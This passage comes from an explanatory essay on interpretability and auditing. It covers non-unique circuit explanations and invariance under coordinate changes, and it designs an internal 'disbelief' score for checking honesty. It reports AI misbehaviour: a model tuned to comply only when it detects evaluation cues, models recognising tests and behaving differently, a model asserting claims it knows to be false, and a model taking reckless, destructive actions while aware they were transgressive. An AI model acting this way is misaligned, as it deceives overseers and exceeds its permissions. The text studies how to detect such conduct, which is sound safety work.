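Some ambiguity remains even when the coordinates stay fixed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for every possible explanation to be checked. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

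The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 ways to do this with perfect swap accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

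As hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

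These counts probably overstate how much the explanations disagree. Some circuits may differ only by a redundant connection, and a circuit that can compute XOR on its own isn't necessarily what the whole network relies on. The networks and tasks are also tiny. But Méloux and colleagues worked with individual neurons and allowed no rotations, so a stricter choice of group wouldn't have made the explanation unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, a 2026 paper on causal abstraction, notes that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in a network a variable is represented.

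Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network may accept any explanation that works. An auditor who reports that a model "uses this algorithm" makes a stronger claim and would have to rule out the alternatives.

### Coordinate-free interpretability

In the forum post *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks which properties of a network would remain invariant if we allowed every smooth, reversible change of coordinates at every layer, including bending and uneven stretching as well as rotation.

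Near any one activation, the rank of the layer's Jacobian is the only property that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The rank is the number of independent directions that the layer passes on. If a layer has 512 inputs and 512 outputs but its output depends only on a 22-dimensional summary of its input, that remains true in any coordinates. We can change every other local property by choosing coordinates that turn the Jacobian into any other matrix of the same size and rank.

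Smooth, reversible changes also preserve topology across the whole space. For example, the activations that a layer maps to zero might form a line or a closed loop, and no such change can turn one into the other. If a model arranges the days of the week in a loop, they stay in a loop, with the same neighbours. But these changes don't preserve distances, angles, straight lines or any meaningful notion of a direction for refusal or deception.

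Wentworth doesn't expect this to be enough. He guesses that low-dimensional summaries would provide a bit less than half of what interpretability needs, and that the rest of topology would add a small amount. For example, we learn nothing from finding that a layer's computation is sparse, because we can always choose coordinates in which it is. He therefore suggests looking for reasons to allow fewer changes of coordinates, perhaps from the data, the training process, or how sensitive a coordinate system is to small changes in the weights.

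Commenters on the post pointed out that the architecture already supplies such reasons. One noted that activation functions such as ReLU pick out the neurons' own axes. Wentworth replied that this isn't enough once nonlinear changes are allowed. Another commenter suggested allowing only changes that result in a neural network of the same kind. A ReLU network's function then determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling neurons, except in networks that could compute the same function with fewer parameters. The commenter added that training may push real networks close to these exceptions.

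A third commenter proposed using the directions along which activations are largest on average over a set of inputs. These directions are well defined if we allow only rotations, as Wentworth acknowledged, but not if we also allow stretching. So restricting the changes to those the architecture allows restores most of the structure that interpretability researchers rely on.

### Weights, mechanism and function

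A claim about a network's internals can concern its weights, its mechanism or its function. The weights are the numbers in a particular file. The mechanism is how the network gets from input to output, regardless of the coordinates used to describe it. The function is just which output goes with each input.

Two networks can have the same function without any architectural symmetry connecting them. Suppose two ReLU networks each have one input x and two hidden neurons:

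- Network A computes 2·ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(−x).
- Network B computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x).

Both networks output 2·ReLU(x) for every x. But reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors can't turn A into B, because A has a neuron that responds to negative inputs and B doesn't. They also respond differently to interventions. Deleting the first neuron reduces A's output to zero, but only halves B's. The pair is one of the exceptions the commenter had in mind, since either network could compute the same function with a single neuron.

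Geiger and colleagues give an example more relevant to an audit. One circuit solves the two-pair task by checking whether each pair matches and comparing the results. A second circuit also checks the first pair but never uses the result, because another component computes the answer directly from all four symbols. A probe could read "the first pair matches" from either circuit, but flipping that value changes only the first circuit's answer.

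This difference disappears under a sufficiently flexible map. In the second circuit, the unused check and the final answer agree exactly when the second pair matches, so a nonlinear recoding can reconstruct the missing comparison. If such recodings are allowed, the second circuit counts as implementing the first circuit's algorithm. No linear map can do this, because the four combinations of results sit at the corners of a square and the recoding has to turn one of its diagonals into a side.

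A property that depends only on the function a network computes can't distinguish these circuits. "The model never writes insecure code" is one such property. Looking inside the model can help establish it, as the probes on the sleeper agents did, but testing every input would give the same answer, so inspection reveals no further fact about the model here. Inspection does reduce the need for testing, which is very useful when nobody can test every input.

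A property of the mechanism can distinguish the circuits. This matters because auditors see only a sample of inputs, and two mechanisms that agree on the sample may differ elsewhere. Two models that agree on every input would do the same good or harm, but pruning or retraining them can end that agreement, as deleting one neuron does in the ReLU example.

In Singh's experiments, two copies that differed only by an exact symmetry diverged when trained further with Adam. Predicting the result of further training may therefore require knowing about the weights as well as the mechanism.

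### How large should the group be?

Yao and colleagues' test requires the group to contain every symmetry of the architecture at the reading point. Algebra determines this lower limit.

No comparable theorem sets the upper limit. At a minimum, if the claim is about mechanism, the group shouldn't contain changes that make networks with different mechanisms count as the same. The claim should also be falsifiable. The maps between a network and an algorithm are too flexible if they can match the algorithm to a network with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did, or if the match disappears on new inputs.

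| Changes that count as rewriting | What a claim can still refer to | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and one overall scale | Angles and relative distances | Swaps can still link unrelated directions, under strict conditions |
| Any invertible linear map | Linear separability; subspaces | All full-rank representations match if there are too few inputs; swaps link unrelated directions more easily |
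| Any smooth, reversible map | The number of dimensions a layer passes on; loops and holes | Directions, distances and sparsity lose their meaning |
| Any reversible map | Which inputs share an activation | Almost any algorithm fits almost any network |

The gap between the limits depends on where in the network the activations are read. For the values in an attention head, the lower limit already includes every invertible linear map, so Kornblith and colleagues' result applies to any comparison of values. For a head with 128 dimensions, however, the result stops applying once there are somewhat more than 128 inputs. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, the lower limit includes only rotations and one overall scale. Researchers who allow all linear maps there choose to discard angles, and they need thousands of inputs before they can learn anything from the comparison.

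Yao and colleagues measure the strength of a claim by the largest group of transformations under which it still holds. This works for comparing claims that could turn out false. The claim "some reversible map matches this model to an honest algorithm" holds under every reversible change of coordinates, but under Sutter and colleagues' assumptions it would be true of any model that did the task correctly, whatever its mechanism.

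## How could an alignment requirement on internal states be written and checked?

Auditors can't test a model on every input, so they have a reason to look at its internal states. This helps only if they can say which measurement result would count as a violation and show that the measurement would detect a violation if one occurred.

### What behavioural tests leave open

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues formally for examining a model's internal states. A behavioural test consists of finitely many interactions, and a model may respond to signals that it is being tested, such as the style of the prompts. Suppose one model always refuses harmful requests, and another refuses them only when it detects such a signal. If the signal is present throughout the test, both models produce the same data, and no analysis of that data can tell them apart. A good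 result therefore shows only that the model behaves as required under the test conditions.

Santos-Grueiro also built a model of this kind by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, using only ordinary supervised training. The model complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation, and diverged when prompts with the same meaning lacked them.

Behavioural tests are still useful under this argument. Santos-Grueiro accepts that they find real failures and measure compliance within the tested domain. The argument also doesn't show that internal measurements would be enough, because activations recorded during a test come from finitely many inputs too, and a model that lies only outside tests need not represent any lie during one. But internal access lets auditors look for an internal representation of being tested, or suppress it and see whether the model behaves differently.

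### A first draft that any rotated model would pass

Consider the requirement "When the model asserts something, it does not internally represent it as false." A first attempt at making this measurable might be:

> Let d be the 4,096 numbers in the attached file. Whenever the model makes an assertion, the cosine between d and the model's activation must be below 0.2.

This requirement doesn't specify where in the network to measure the cosine, so we can't tell which rewritings of the network must preserve it. We will measure it in the residual stream after layer 20, at the last token of the assertion.

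The next problem is the file. If somebody rotates the stream, the activations move but d doesn't. The cosine between d and a randomly rotated activation is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the model passes easily whatever it represents. To avoid this, the requirement should specify how to compute the direction instead of listing its entries. Take one list of assertions that the model believes and another list that it disbelieves. Let μ_T and μ_F be the average activations on the two lists, and let

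w = μ_F − μ_T.

This direction rotates with the network.

The threshold of 0.2 also has no fixed meaning, because the cosine depends on the activation's other components. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for believed assertions and 4 for disbelieved ones, and the second is the same for every text. If the second coordinate is 5, the cosines with (1, 0) are about 0.196 and 0.62, so only believed assertions fall below the threshold and pass. If it is 20, the cosines are about 0.05 and 0.196, so both kinds pass.

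A better score measures where an activation falls between the two averages:

s = (h − μ_T)·w / (μ_F − μ_T)·w.

The average believed assertion scores 0 and the average disbelieved one scores 1. In the example, an activation whose first coordinate is 3.4 scores 0.8, whether the second coordinate is 5 or 20. Rotations preserve the dot products, and doubling the stream multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by four, so neither changes s. In a LayerNorm model, the average of an activation's coordinates is arbitrary, so we subtract it first. After that, none of the stream's exact symmetries changes s, apart from the tiny effect of the constant ε in the normalization step.

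The same score might not stay fixed for attention values, because rewritings can stretch some axes more than others. We could fix this by replacing w with wΣ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each list. The vector wΣ⁻¹ changes by the same rule as a probe, so the score stays fixed, but estimating Σ⁻¹ requires more examples than coordinates.

We can then set the threshold at the score that 1% of honest assertions in a separate list exceed. This defines the threshold by its false-alarm rate, which has the same meaning in every model.

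Finally, an auditor should run the whole pipeline on rotated and rescaled copies of the network and compare every verdict, in case a step like the shuffling in Karasan's experiment still depends on the coordinates.

### Does the score measure belief?

If the lists simply contain true and false facts, the repaired score could still measure the wrong thing, because w may track what is true in the world or which sentences sound odd, rather than what the model believes. The lists should contain only claims on which the model gives consistent answers to neutral questions. Some of those answers should be wrong, so that what the model believes can be distinguished from what is true. The lists should also include falsehoods that the model writes without asserting them, such as a character's lie in a novel.

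A score like this must also be tested on known violations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the developer's tests of the model, describes behavior that could supply them. When it judged the harm to be low, Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to go along with instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. A score for disbelief should be high in such cases.

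Good results on these lists could still come from the words alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability methods produce similar artefacts, and proposes repeating an analysis on B copies of the network with random weights. Then

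p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to linear probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. At every layer, the probes were much more accurate than guessing, but not significantly more accurate than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. As with sparse autoencoders trained on random networks, the words alone can explain this, because a word such as "terrible" reveals much of the sentiment. The probes' accuracy is therefore not evidence that BERT learned a representation of sentiment, though it may still have one.

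In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. For comparison, the researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the later layers. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and probes on the last random layer still explained 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better. The same comparison would show how much of the truth score comes from the words before the model has combined them into a claim.

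*The Dead Salmons* also lists random rotations of the activations as a possible comparison. This can't work for a score like s, because a rotated copy with a refitted direction does exactly as well as the original, so p is always 1. Rotated copies test whether a result depends on coordinates, while random weights test whether it reflects something the model learned.

As the paper acknowledges, outperforming a random network is a weak test. A stronger one is to add w to the activation while the model makes an assertion it believes, and see whether it retracts the assertion or later calls it false. Removing the signal is less informative, as the paper illustrates with a very small system in which two internal variables, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either is 1. Suppose, similarly, that A and B both record that a claim is false, and that either record makes the model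 correct itself. Removing A then changes nothing, because B remains, and an auditor might conclude that A has no effect. Setting A to "false" during a true assertion shows that it does, because the model then corrects itself. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate such pathways.

More data doesn't always remove this ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits about equally well. It argues that researchers who think a network implements one algorithm, and that better methods will find it, still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. For the truth score, an auditor could compute several directions, using different samples of the texts and different fitting methods, and report how often they give different results.

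### The repaired requirement

A fuller version might read as follows. The numbers are only examples.

> The auditor computes the score s in the residual stream after layer 20, at the last token of each assertion in the audit, using the two specified lists of texts. The threshold is the score that 1% of held-out honest assertions exceed, and at most 2% of the audited assertions may exceed it. The result counts only if four conditions hold. At least 90% of held-out assertions that the model disbelieves must exceed the same threshold. Every verdict must be the same on ten rewritten copies of the model. The score must separate the two lists better than it does in 100 copies with random layers. Adding w must make the model treat its own true assertions as false. The auditor repeats the whole procedure after every update to the model.

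| Repair | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Name the reading point | Invariance, because it determines the allowed rewritings; also meaning, because signals differ between layers and tokens |
| Compute the direction from texts | Invariance |
| Measure position between two averages | Invariance |
| Set the threshold by a false-alarm rate | Meaning: the test is equally strict in every model |
| Repeat on rewritten copies | Invariance |
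| Use texts that separate belief from truth and assertion from fiction | Meaning |
| Require the score to catch known violations | Meaning |
| Compare with random networks | Meaning |
| Add the signal and observe the effect | Meaning |
| Refit after each update | Neither exactly: no rewriting rule connects the old activations to the new ones |
| Revalidate after each update | Meaning |

The share of assertions the score flags is not the share the model disbelieves. If the score catches a fraction c of disbelieved assertions and wrongly flags a fraction f of honest ones, and it flags a fraction a overall, the estimated share of disbelieved assertions is

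(a − f) / (c − f).

Suppose the score flags 3% of a model's assertions, including 1% of those the model believes, and catches 90% of its lies. The model then disbelieves about 2.2% of what it asserts. But auditors would probably have measured the 90% on lies that they told the model to tell. If the score catches only 30% of the lies a model tells unprompted, the model disbelieves about 6.9% of what it asserts. Checks on rewritten copies can't reveal this error, because it would be the same in every copy.

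### Monitors, standards and training objectives

A monitor's operator can store w as a fixed list of numbers, use a checksum to confirm that the weights file hasn't changed, and skip most of the invariance repairs until the next update. The repairs that concern meaning are still needed, and false alarms matter more. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a monitor that reads a million honest assertions a day raises 10,000 false alarms.

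A standard for many developers can't refer to "layer 20", because models differ in depth. It could instead require the auditor to use the layer where the score works best on texts the developer hasn't seen. It also has to allow for the symmetries of every architecture it covers. Yao and colleagues count two claims as directly comparable only if they concern the same kind of object and treat the same changes as rewritings; otherwise, somebody has to supply an explicit map between the objects. Directly comparing scores from one developer's residual stream with scores from another's attention values would therefore be a mistake. Detection and false-alarm rates are easier to compare, provided both developers use the same test cases.

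A standard also has to limit the developer's choices. *The Dead Salmons* acknowledges that its framework doesn't stop researchers from defining a task so that their favoured explanation wins, and asks only that they report their choices. That may be enough for a scientific paper, but a developer who wants to pass an audit could try many layers and lists and submit the best result. The auditor should therefore fix these choices in advance and keep some of the texts secret. If no score detects the known violations in a model, the auditor should report that the requirement couldn't be checked, because passing the model would reward developers for making models hard to read.

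A training objective needs all these safeguards. Training a model on a measure can also change the measure's value without changing the model's behavior.

### Combining internal and behavioural evidence

Reis and La Cava propose *strategic diversity*: training a model with one kind of method and using quite different ones to look for misalignment. They warn that a pipeline built from similar methods may be "doomed to success", because its checks miss the same problems as its training. They draw several design principles from immunology and cybersecurity. For example, the body suppresses immune cells that react too strongly to its own tissue, and they suggest that developers likewise restrain detectors that raise too many false alarms. Barez and colleagues also see the two kinds of evidence as complementary, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of interpretability.

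Combining a behavioural test with an internal one helps more when they miss different models. Suppose the behavioural test misses 10% of misaligned models and the internal one misses 20%. If the failures are independent, only 2% get past both. If the internal test misses every model that the behavioural one misses, 10% get past both, and the internal test adds nothing. A model that recognises tests could cause such shared failures, because if it tells the truth during the audit, neither its answers nor its truth score will reveal that it lies elsewhere. Researchers should therefore measure how often both methods miss the same planted problem, instead of assuming that the failures are independent.

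Another proposal is that developers design models to be interpretable, so that auditors, insurers and buyers can inspect them. Barez and colleagues survey such methods, including training networks with few nonzero weights. Sparsity could also reduce the number of ways to rewrite a network without changing what it computes. A general rotation turns a matrix of mostly zeros into one with hardly any, so a standard that admits only sparse networks would exclude the rotated version, though it would still allow reordering coordinates and flipping their signs. A claim about a single coordinate would then depend much less on arbitrary choices. An auditor would still have to show that the coordinate tracked honesty, and the developer might have to accept a less capable model.

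### What system cards report

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported internal measurements in several 2026 system cards. The September card for Mythos 5.1 lists them under the reliability of its alignment assessment, where they serve as a check on the behavioural tests. The card sets no pass mark like the one in the worked requirement.

Many of these measurements concern evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic measured awareness that the model doesn't mention in its April card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of that card, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The summary also breaks the results down by turn:

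| Evidence of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal evidence | 9.4% |
| Internal evidence only | 6.5% |
| In the model's text only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The turns in which the model wrote that it might be in a test provide a check on the internal measurement. They make up 1.1% of all turns, and the measurement clearly detected awareness in only about 27% of them (0.3% of all turns). The model may have represented the awareness at a token the researchers didn't read, or mentioned testing without representing the situation as a test. But if the measurement misses unspoken awareness as often, the true rate is much higher than the reported one.

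The measured rate also depends on whether turns or transcripts are counted. Clear internal evidence appeared in 6.8% of turns but, by the summary's count, in 29% of transcripts. If turns were independent, a five-turn transcript would have about a 30% chance of containing at least one such turn. Longer transcripts would raise the transcript rate even if the model stayed the same.

The most recent figures come from the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports how they were produced. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

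In the four-part test, the object is a set of internal readouts, the procedure includes the investigator and the judge, and the conclusion is a share of transcripts. If the readouts are feature strengths or word scores, rotating the stream doesn't change them as long as the tools rotate with it. The claim about a single model therefore probably doesn't depend on coordinates.

The comparison between models is less reliable. A more sensitive readout or a more lenient judge could raise the share without any change in awareness. With 200 transcripts per model, the difference between 35% and 43% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points and could easily be due to chance, though that would be unlikely with 2,000. The 29% for Mythos Preview isn't comparable with these figures, because it counted transcripts in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test.

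cheema's main criticism is that the card hardly estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. This is a question about causes, and a judge's opinion that a readout explains a choice is weaker evidence than an intervention that changes the choice.

Anthropic had tried such an intervention on an earlier model. The commentator thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the finding that inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same suspicion would guard against misuse in real use. thezvi thinks it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right. One could repeat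 the intervention on misuse requests taken from real use, and check how often the model suspects a test when it gets those requests without the intervention.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the intervention reduced the model's statements about being tested more reliably than it reduced its unspoken awareness of being tested. If much of that awareness remained, the experiment may underestimate how much the model's good behaviour depends on it. Before interpreting such a result, researchers should use a separate readout to check that they removed the state they meant to remove.

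A claim in the June card for Claude Mythos 5 is closer to the worked requirement. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses indicate it was aware these actions were transgressive. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that, for the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder trained on activations about two-thirds of the way through the network. Its features included "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to find which features mattered causally.

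If the June claim rests on features like these, rotating the stream wouldn't affect it. It is harder to establish whether the features show awareness. A feature for wrongdoing may be active because the transcript describes a forbidden action, whether or not the model judges its own action to be wrong. To tell these apart, researchers could compare the model's activations when it takes an action without permission, when it takes the same action with permission, and when it reads about another agent taking it. Awareness of its own wrongdoing should produce a strong signal only in the first case. Researchers could then suppress the signal and see whether the model takes the action more often.

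The autoencoder for Mythos Preview was trained on a snapshot from post-training. If the model was trained further before release, someone would need to check that the autoencoder still reconstructed the released model's activations well and that the features still responded to the same things.
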